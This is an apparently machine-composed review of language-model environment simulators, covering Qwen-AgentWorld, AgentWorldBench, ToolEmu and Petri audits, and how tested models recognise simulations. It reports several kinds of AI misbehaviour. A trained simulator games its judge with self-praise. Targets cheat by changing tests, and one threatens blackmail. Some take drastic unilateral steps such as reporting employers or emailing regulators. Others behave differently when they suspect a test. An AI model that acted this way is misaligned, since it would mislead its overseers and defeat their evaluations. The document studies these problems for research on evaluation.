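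*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes two versions of the model, with 35 and 397 billion parameters. Both simulate terminals, coding tools, web search, tools that agents call through the MCP standard, and the screens of phones, websites and desktop computers. They represent the screens as text.

### A prompt in five parts

Every session starts from a prompt with up to five parts:

- a task description, which tells the model to predict a terminal's exact output and keep track of side effects
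- the possible actions, which for a terminal are keystrokes and the number of seconds the agent then waits
- the initial state, such as the operating system, installed packages, free disk space and working directory
- demonstrations, a few example commands with their outputs
- a simulation instruction, which sets special conditions for the session

The waiting time matters because a terminal can show output from a command that is still running. In one demonstration, the agent enters `git clone`, which downloads a project, and the screen shows only that the download has started. The agent then types nothing, waits three seconds, and sees that the download has finished. A simulator therefore has to track which programs are still running.

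Developers can use the simulation instruction to create a situation on demand. In the published example, the machine should have only 2 GB of free disk space, and installing PyTorch should fail while one file is being unpacked. Afterwards, `df -h`, which reports disk space, should show `/tmp` as full. But the initial state in the same prompt gives the machine 41 GB of free space. The model has to use one figure or the other, and an agent that ran `df -h` before the installation would see which one it used.

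From then on, Qwen-AgentWorld bases each prediction on the interaction history. It writes out reasoning before each prediction, but the formula for its input doesn't include reasoning from earlier turns, so it has to work out the current state again for every command.

### Three stages of training

The team used more than 10 million recorded sessions. In the first stage, they trained an existing Qwen model to predict the recorded outputs without writing any reasoning. This stage also included training on texts about subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity, because simulating a hospital's computer system, for example, requires some medical knowledge.

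Many outputs mostly repeat the request, and the team found that these added noise to training. For each exchange, it therefore calculated the share of the request's words that reappear in the output (overlap) and the share of the output's words that are new (novelty). If a request has four different words and the output repeats them all and adds one, the overlap is 100% and the novelty is 20%. The model then learns from only 5% of that output's tokens, although the exchange stays in the history. Some silent changes of state may be treated the same way, since after a successful `rm` the screen shows little more than the typed command and a new prompt.

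The second stage taught the model to reason before predicting. A general-purpose model wrote three predictions with reasoning for each of 10,250 examples, and an LLM judge picked the best. The team dropped examples where even the best prediction was too weak, which left 7,094.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples, 34,000 of them from terminals. An LLM judge compared each prediction with the real output and gave five scores from 1 to 5. Some examples also had a short program that checked the prediction and returned pass or fail. The team combined the two signals at a ratio of 9 to 1. If this is a weighting within each example, the reward is

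R = 0.9 × 5m + 0.1 × 25v

where m is the judge's average score and v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A prediction that gets full marks from the judge but fails the check then earns 22.5, while one that passes with an average of 4 earns 20.5. The check can therefore correct the judge only when their disagreement is small.

### Praising its own output

During reinforcement learning, the model learned to add praise for its own work to the predicted output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised the judge's scores without improving the simulation. The praise also makes the terminal output wrong, because a command like `cp` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. An agent that practised on such a simulator might learn to wait for a confirmation that a real machine doesn't print.

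The team took three measures against this. Part of the reward came from executable checks, which praise could not sway. The team instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever earlier commands determine the output, so extra words there earned nothing. The training code also sent the judge only the predicted output, which kept out any praise in the model's reasoning but not praise in the prediction itself. The team reports stable training with the combined reward but gives no figure for how much self-praise remained.

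Training also collapsed quickly when the team used several commands from the same session as separate examples, because their histories were largely identical. Using one command per session solved this. Two other rewards worked badly. Learning was slow when the judge compared the new prediction with an older model's and picked the one closer to the real output. The model hardly improved when the judge classified each output as real or predicted, partly because a perfect prediction is indistinguishable from real output.

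With the final reward, the smaller model learned formatting first. Its format score reached 90% of its total gain within about 90 training steps, while its consistency score took about 250. Consistency rose from 2.81 to 3.10 out of 5. Factual accuracy rose from 2.03 to 2.26 and remained the lowest of the five scores.

In another experiment, the team skipped the first two stages and used only terminal examples in the last one. The model's terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its score on coding tools rose from 52.0 to 63.5 without any examples of them. The team concludes that the model had learned how environments behave in general. But the gains on other kinds of task appeared within the first ten training steps, which would also fit the simpler explanation that the model quickly learned what sort of answer the judge scores highly.

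### How AgentWorldBench scores a prediction

To test such models, the team built AgentWorldBench by recording agents as they worked on tasks from existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a Linux terminal. The recordings include what the real machines returned. The agents in the terminal sessions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The team sampled the first and last commands of each session and three random ones in between, then kept a random half of all samples. This left 2,170 samples, 354 of them from terminal sessions.

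The judge, GPT-5.2, sees the prediction next to the real output and scores five things:

- **Format:** the prompt, line breaks and layout are right.
- **Factuality:** the stated facts are correct.
- **Consistency:** the output fits everything that happened earlier.
- **Realism:** the output looks and behaves like the real one.
- **Quality:** nothing important is missing, and the output is not much too long.

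The benchmark score is the average of the five on a scale from 0 to 100. How strictly the judge compares the two outputs depends on the content:

| Content | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Determined by the session | `cat` on a file that the agent wrote earlier | exact match |
| On the machine before the session | `ls` in a directory that the session has not touched | right format and plausible |
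| Created while a program runs | a process number or a clock time | right format and sensible range |

A predicted process number of 42731 therefore scores as well as the real 18204. These rules avoid most of the penalties that EnvSimBench and ReconPotBench gave for harmless differences.

The team also tried Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. Gemini was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest, but the judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. All three gave their highest scores for format and consistency and their lowest for factual accuracy.

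### Terminal scores

| Model | Terminal | Average of all seven areas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.18 | 56.59 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 57.73 | 58.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.51 | 57.80 |
| The same 397-billion model before this training | 55.30 | 54.74 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion parameters | 53.96 | 56.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 | 58.25 |
| The same 35-billion model before this training | 46.13 | 47.73 |

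The training clearly helped the smaller model, which gained almost 8 points on terminals, while the larger one gained 2.4. When Long and colleagues compared pairs of systems on the same 354 samples, the standard error of the difference was around 1.1 points. If that also holds here, the larger model's gain is probably real, but the difference between its score and Opus 4.8's could easily be due to chance.

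The developer of Qwen-AgentWorld built this benchmark, which may have biased the choice of tasks. The model's training reward also used the same five scores as the benchmark and the same rules for different kinds of content. Unlike the other models, Qwen-AgentWorld was therefore trained for this way of scoring.

Long and colleagues later ran the benchmark with the official judge. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 60.65 on terminals with just the standard prompt, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.76. DeepSeek's score is higher than any in the original results, but the two papers used different settings, so the comparison is uncertain. Almost half of the gap between the two models came from format, where DeepSeek scored 77.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.2. They were nearly equal on consistency, at 66.7 and 65.2.

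### Executable checks of state

*Qwen-AgentWorld* tests state more directly in its appendix. The test uses commands whose output depends on an earlier change, such as reading a file that the agent had written or running a program after setting a variable. For each command, a separate program checks whether the predicted output is consistent with the change. The table shows the percentage of predictions that passed.

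| Model | Terminal | Coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| The same model before this training | 42.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| The same model before this training | 28.0 | 20.6 |

Even the best model failed more than 40% of the terminal cases, although every history was correct. The judges nevertheless rated models highly on the quality these cases test, probably because many commands in an ordinary session don't depend on a change made much earlier.

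The percentages are consistent with 82 terminal cases and 63 coding-tool cases. On terminals, the larger model therefore passed only seven more cases after its training, and the differences among the top models may be due to chance. The gain on coding tools is much clearer, at 16 cases. For web search, the larger model's consistency fell from 67.2% to 61.8%.

The appendix also reports a test of whether a simulator returns an error when a command should fail. On terminals, training raised the larger model's score from 65.7% to 77.7%, but GPT-5.4 reached 88.7%. The paper's text ranks Qwen-AgentWorld second across all the executable checks, but its table ranks it fourth, behind GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen-AgentWorld ranked first with the judge but lower on these checks, so some of its lead may come from training on the judge's criteria. However, the checks aren't fully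 independent of the judge, because the team kept only those that agreed with the judge's labels.

### Counting letters and correcting itself

The team also read 129 of the model's reasoning texts, 32 of them from terminals. In the terminal texts, the model wrote "Wait!" an average of almost 17 times per command, usually to check or correct something.

In one session, the model had to predict the output of `wc -c`, which counts the bytes in a file, several commands after the file's contents had appeared on the screen. It counted the text letter by letter, including the line breaks, and correctly predicted 53. In another session, a web request failed because a missing program had kept the server from starting. The model traced the consequences through six steps and predicted the correct error message.

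Written reasoning doesn't let the model compute every output. It correctly gave identical files identical SHA-256 checksums, but that requires only copying the first one. When a program drew random numbers from a fixed seed, the model wrote in its reasoning that it could not work them out, and it produced output in the right format instead. The examples come from sessions the team selected for demonstration, so they show that the model can reason this way but not how often it succeeds.

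### What teacher-forced evaluation hides

AgentWorldBench is teacher-forced, but a simulator in use has to continue from its own outputs. The hypothetical session below shows how much this difference can matter. The directory starts with one file, `app.conf`, and the simulator makes the same mistake at the second command in both versions.

| Command | Real machine | Prediction, teacher-forced | Prediction, free-running |
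|---|---|---|---|
| `mv app.conf old.conf` | (nothing) | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| `ls` | `old.conf` | `app.conf  old.conf` | `app.conf  old.conf` |
| `cat app.conf` | no such file | no such file | `port=8080` |
| `wc -l app.conf` | no such file | no such file | `1 app.conf` |

In the teacher-forced version, the real listing replaces the wrong one before the third command, so the model's input shows that `app.conf` is gone, and the model gets three of four outputs right. In the free-running version, it gets only one right. But its last three outputs are consistent with one another, and an agent could then edit a file that doesn't exist.

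Because of teacher forcing, the benchmark also never tests whether a model stays consistent with what it has invented, which every history-conditioned simulator has to do. When the agent opens a file that was on the machine before the session, the judge accepts any plausible text, but the history for the next prediction contains the real text instead of the model's. Models did badly at this kind of consistency on ReconPotBench.

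*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) compares the two methods directly. In each of its 255 scenarios, a model receives the Python code of a small service, such as an in-memory file system, and the calls made so far. The code or the stored data is then changed, and the model must predict the replies to 40 further calls. In one scenario, a service counts requests, and the change makes it reject any request for a single unit. After one such rejection, a request for three units should bring the count to 3 rather than 4, which a model can get right only by accounting for the earlier rejection.

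Zhang scored the replies that the change affects, because a program that ignored the change would get 75.7% of all replies right. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 54.3% to 61.7% of the affected replies right when they could see the correct earlier replies, and 24.8% to 33.2% when they saw their own earlier replies instead. In the second condition, at most 1.2% of the scenarios had no error in any of the 40 replies.

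Zhang concludes that errors compound, but a third condition makes this less certain. When the history contained no replies to the later calls, the models scored 23.2% to 29.0%, slightly lower than when it contained their own replies. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from losing the correct replies, which contain a lot of information about the state. A program that only repeated the last visible reply to the same call got 19.3% of the affected replies right when it could see the correct replies, and 2.2% in the free-running condition.

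In another test, Long and colleagues had an agent solve household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game that a language model simulated from a prompt. The agent succeeded in 97% of the simulated games. When they repeated the same actions in the real game, only 3% succeeded, although the agent solved 93% when it played the real game directly. In a published example, the agent uses a `put` command that the game doesn't support, and the simulator accepts it and continues as if the object had moved. If the agent used that command in most games, this one error about the rules could explain much of the drop, even if the simulator forgot nothing.

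With Trace2Env, which adds an explicit state and knowledge from recorded sessions, 85% of the simulated solutions worked in the real game. The study didn't test the effect of the explicit state alone in the game, but it did on AgentWorldBench's terminal samples, where removing the state lowered the score by about 1 point, with a standard error of 0.8. A small effect is expected in a teacher-forced test, because the real outputs in the history already reveal much of the state. The result is therefore weak evidence about how useful an explicit state would be in a live session.

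Qwen-AgentWorld was also trained with teacher forcing. The model always predicted one output from a real history, so it had no practice in continuing after a mistake. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that predict video or physical movement, and adds that an agent may learn to exploit a simulator's errors. Several of the remedies it surveys help, but none eliminates the problem.

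Neither Zhang nor Long and colleagues tested Qwen-AgentWorld itself. Qwen has released the weights of the 35-billion-parameter version, so others could let an agent work in its simulated terminal and then run the same commands on a real machine that starts in the same state.

### Agents trained in the simulator

The team used Qwen-AgentWorld in free-running sessions, but scored the agents trained in them rather than the simulator's consistency. The first experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles everyday computer work such as email, scheduling and managing files. The team used a small number of real sessions to generate about 4,000 simulated environments, each with an initial state, a task and success criteria. It then trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in these environments with reinforcement learning, allowing up to 50 exchanges per task.

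| Simulator used in training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, not trained as a simulator | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Both benchmarks test this kind of work, and the scores are averages of three runs. The agent gained 4.3 and 7.1 points with Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator and almost nothing with Qwen3.6-Plus. This suggests that simulator quality matters, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the special training. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 50.58 on simulated terminals, well below the 55.30 that Qwen-AgentWorld's base model scored before that training. The base model would have been a fairer control.

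The results were more mixed for agents that call tools through MCP. Practice in a plain simulation lowered the agent's score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5, and raised its score on MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks, only from 21.5 to 24.6. When the team added detailed instructions for each simulated session, the scores reached 36.1 on Tool Decathlon and 33.8 on MCPMark.

The team summarises its experience as "state is the bottleneck", meaning that without a sufficiently detailed initial state, the simulation is less faithful and the agent gains less. This is consistent with what happens when a simulator must invent a machine as it goes along. But the MCP comparison does not isolate the initial state, because the added instructions also specified which errors to produce, which information to withhold and what final state the agent had to reach to succeed. Any of these could have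 made the practice more useful. A cleaner experiment would vary only how much of the initial state the simulator receives and keep the other instructions the same.

Holding back information in simulated web search affected what agents learned. The team invented about 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of several hundred made-up facts, and told the simulator to give only partial answers in its list of results. After 60 training steps, an agent that practised in this simulation scored 50.3 on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, while one that practised with a real search engine scored 45.6. It also opened more full pages, about 4 per task compared with 1.5. The simulation was deliberately less helpful than a real search engine, so the advantage didn't come from closer imitation of one.

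Finally, the team trained an agent to predict outputs itself, without a simulator. The team took a 35-billion-parameter model that had already learned to use tools and gave it only the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model predicts one output at a time. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 33.25 to 39.55, although this training included no tool calls. The predictions it made in its reasoning about what a command would return were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. Consistency over a long session matters much less in this use, because the real terminal's output corrects the agent's predictions after every command.

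## Simulated tools in safety tests: ToolEmu and Petri

An agent with access to a company's files and bank account might delete the wrong data or pay the wrong person, so testing it on a live system is risky. Safety testers therefore have one language model invent the files, emails and command results that the tested model sees. This lets them try dangerous situations without real damage, even with tools that nobody has built yet. When developers train an agent with a simulator like Qwen-AgentWorld, later tests on real systems can reveal what the agent learned wrongly. But in a safety test, testers judge the model from the simulated session itself, so a contradiction in the session can lead them to the wrong verdict.

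### ToolEmu

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced ToolEmu in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. In ToolEmu, GPT-4 simulates the tools. Its prompt contains a specification of each tool, the agent's earlier calls with their replies, and the new call, which makes ToolEmu a history-conditioned simulation. In an adversarial version, the prompt also describes the risk being tested, so that GPT-4 can generate circumstances in which a careless agent would cause harm. GPT-4 then rates the finished session for safety, using a separate prompt.

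The test set has 144 cases and 36 toolkits, including a terminal, email and banking. The user's instruction typically leaves out something important, so a safe agent should check before it acts.

People then reviewed a sample of the sessions and judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could have happened with real tools. The other 31.2% could be due to impossible tool results or to errors in the automatic rating of realistic sessions. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases according to that rating. If 68.8% of its failures were genuine, the true rate would be about 16%, not counting any failures the rating missed.

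Ruan and colleagues also tried to reproduce seven severe failures from the simulated terminal on a real one, and succeeded with six. This took about eight hours, compared with less than 15 minutes in the simulation. Seven cases is a small sample, but this is the most direct check of the simulation because a real machine supplied the outputs. The agents and the emulator are now far out of date, so none of these percentages describes a current system.

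### Who writes the tool results in Petri

Petri is an open-source tool for testing how models behave in invented situations. Anthropic introduced it in October 2025 to avoid building each test environment by hand (*Petri*, 2025). Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs with the third version.

Each Petri test, or audit, involves three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The target is the model being tested. The auditor gets a short description of a scenario and simulates everything the target interacts with. The judge reads and scores the finished session. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor declares whatever tools the scenario needs and makes up their results, and no real code runs. If the target enters `cat config.txt`, the auditor invents the file's contents. An audit lasts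 up to 30 turns by default.

The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. This removes the abandoned branch from the target's context but not from the auditor's. Suppose the target deletes `notes.txt` and the auditor returns to a point before the deletion. The file should exist again, so the auditor has to ignore the deletion that is still in its context.

By default, Petri shortens the auditor's context when it is about 90% full, according to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri*. If this removes the contents of a file that the target has read during a long audit, the auditor may have to invent them again.

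Anthropic acknowledged in Petri's first release that an auditor may fail to simulate complex software or large calculations correctly. Some auditors had more basic problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its role with the target's in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%.

Meridian Labs' *Approvals* describes Petri's realism filter, which is off by default. Before a message or tool result reaches the target, a model scores its realism from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.6, the auditor gets feedback and has to try again. If the scoring itself fails, the filter lets the message through. The auditor's own model does the scoring unless the tester chooses another.

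The filter receives the conversation so far, so it could detect when a new result contradicts an earlier one. But the common warning signs in its documentation concern how plausible something looks by itself, and a listing with the wrong file size can look plausible.

The judge also rates how realistic the scenario is and flags audits that the auditor failed to carry out validly. Meridian Labs advises testers to check these scores before trusting the scores for the target's behaviour.

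Version 3 has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside the software that developers use with it, such as Claude Code. The target gets the real system prompt and tool definitions, but Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the auditor still writes the tool results, except for a few planning tools. Claude Code also inserts details of the container it runs in, such as the working directory, and these can contradict the auditor's scenario, a problem the hybrid honeypots also had. Dish looks for such details and has the auditor rewrite them.

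### How a contradiction can create a failure

In the following hypothetical audit, a user asks an agent to free up disk space by deleting old logs, but only those with a copy in `/archive`.

| Agent's action | Simulated result | Result on a real machine |
|---|---|---|
| `ls /archive` | `jan.log` | `jan.log` |
| `rm /logs/jan.log` | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| tells the user that a copy of the January log is in `/archive` | the user asks to see it | the user asks to see it |
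| `cat /archive/jan.log` | no such file | the text of the log |

A judge reading the simulated session may conclude that the agent destroyed the only copy and then lied about it, even though the agent followed its instructions and its statement was true at the time. The judge may also miss real harm if the agent deletes a file it should have kept and the simulator continues to list that file.

A person reading the transcript can often resolve a single case like this. The problem is more serious when testers count failures. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that researchers have extended Petri from looking for harmful behaviour to measuring how often it occurs.

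There is little evidence on how many failures arise this way. ToolEmu's 31.2% is an upper limit for its sample, and the Petri studies described here give no comparable figure. Testers could get one by rebuilding the files from a sample of failed coding audits and running the same commands on a real machine, as Ruan and colleagues did.

Other artificial features of an audit can produce misleading results. Lindner and colleagues tested Gemini agents with Gram, a system similar to Petri. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measured rate of sabotage fell to almost zero when the environments were more realistic and the auditor nudged the target less. The result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to each change, or whether contradictions contributed.

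### When the tested model notices

A target model that recognises a simulation may behave differently than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task, such as a scenario that gives the model unusual power, from suspicion caused by the environment, such as inconsistent tool results or implausible users. A tester can remove the environmental causes without changing what the test is about.

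Some target models output remarks that they may be in a test. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, an earlier study found such remarks in 17% to 21% of audits for some models. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes three such cases in 80 ordinary Petri audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In each, the target had detected something odd in the data. One target's output correctly suggested that software was intercepting its command and returning invented output.

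A model can also recognise a test without saying so. To measure how recognisable audits are, researchers show a model one audit and one real session and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons that the audit wins, so an audit indistinguishable from real use should score about 50%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured only 4.6% for ordinary Petri audits in which a coding agent had an opportunity to cheat. However, the model making the comparison knows that one session is a test and the target in an audit doesn't, so a low win rate shows only that the target could have recognised the test.

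Models sometimes suspect a test even when the requests are real. When Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests that users had sent to a chatbot, the models suspected a test in about 1% of their replies. These requests serve as a control, like the real Ubuntu machine in the shelLM trial.

Newer assessments try to detect from a model's internal signals whether it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card (the developer's published assessment) of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's automated audits, internal signals of recognising a test appeared to be connected to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the system card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The 43% figure also covers all reasons for suspicion, so it doesn't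 show how often a tool result made the model suspect a test.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from a few small or indirect experiments. In a tentative test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models that a task that invited cheating was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A contradiction such as a strange file listing might have a smaller effect, because it is a much less clear sign of a test than being told.

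NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports an experiment by Anthropic in a simulated company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail there, but it sometimes did after the researchers switched off internal patterns linked to ideas such as "fictional". This suggests that recognising the scenario as fictional had contributed to the good behaviour, although switching off those patterns may have affected the model in other ways.

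Models don't always behave better when they recognize a simulation. In some of the first Petri audits, models reported their employer to outsiders for plainly harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that they thought the scenario was fictional and were acting out the story. A tester who knows only that the target noticed the simulation therefore can't tell whether it behaved better or worse than it would in real use.

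### Remedies and their measured effect

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in more detail and added the realism filter. On Claude models, the score for voiced suspicion fell by a median of 47.3% with both changes, 37.2% with the filter alone and 21.7% with the new scenarios alone. Most kinds of misbehaviour remained about as common. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but this doesn't necessarily mean they behaved better. The more realistic audits placed opportunities for misbehaviour later and among more ordinary material, and some models missed them.

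Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and program code to copy or adapt. Over 50 audits, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 cheated by changing the tests did not change significantly. With the real material, the comparing model much less often identified an audit as a test because the session looked too clean, but slightly more often because tool results were inconsistent. The auditor still had to track every change to the files from the conversation, and Kissane and colleagues think that the more complicated environments were harder for it to keep track of.

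This remedy also did little for implausible tasks. In a scenario in which a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% with real material. Rewriting the scenario alone raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that giving the auditor a generator of realistic user messages also helped little.

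The project on environment blueprints used something closer to a fixed initial state. Before the audit, language models wrote a detailed plan of the files, tools and people in each scenario. The researchers ran 16 scenarios five times with these plans and five times without, for a total of 160 audits. The auditor invented a new environment each time it had no plan, but when it had one, the directory tree was identical in every run and the file contents were similar.

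The three cases of voiced suspicion all came from the 80 audits without a plan. If the plans had no effect, all three would fall in that half about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the plans reduce suspicion. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports no clear sabotage in either half, which leaves little to compare. The plans specify only the initial state, and the auditor still has to work out every later change.

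Ahlqvist and colleagues tested a more compute-intensive form of realism review. The auditor writes four drafts of each message or tool result and revises each one twice, using criticism from a second copy of the target model. That copy then picks the draft that looks most like real use. The table shows the realism win rate, in per cent, with and without this review, and with and without Dish. The review figures come from up to 149 general scenarios and the Dish figures from 24 coding scenarios, so the two sets are not comparable.

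| Target | Without review | With review | Without Dish | With Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

The gains from review are consistent but may be overstated, because the same model chose the drafts and later made the comparisons. With Dish, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, and voiced suspicion stayed about the same.

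Review also changed the targets' scores for worrying behaviour, which rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the ordinary audits announced the harm openly, but it more often went along when the more realistic audits hid the harm in routine work. GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour had come largely from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, and the more realistic audits no longer created the situations that led to them. These changes come partly from different scenarios, so they don't measure how a model would act in the same situation if it stopped suspecting a test.

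The most realistic audits begin with a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits in which the auditor takes over partway through a recorded session. The realism win rate stayed close to that of the original session, and in 900 audits no target stated outright that it was being tested. One likely reason is that the real outputs at the start give the auditor a lot of evidence about the state, as they do for a simulator in a teacher-forced evaluation. The auditor's later results can still contradict the real outputs.

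None of these experiments isolates the effect of a stored record that code updates after each command. For coding audits, Dish already has a container that could hold real files. The container could run `ls` and `cat`, as the sandbox in SWE-World does, and the auditor would simulate only dangerous or unavailable services. Testers could then compare the number of contradictions and false failures and the rate of suspicion with those in ordinary Dish audits of the same tasks.
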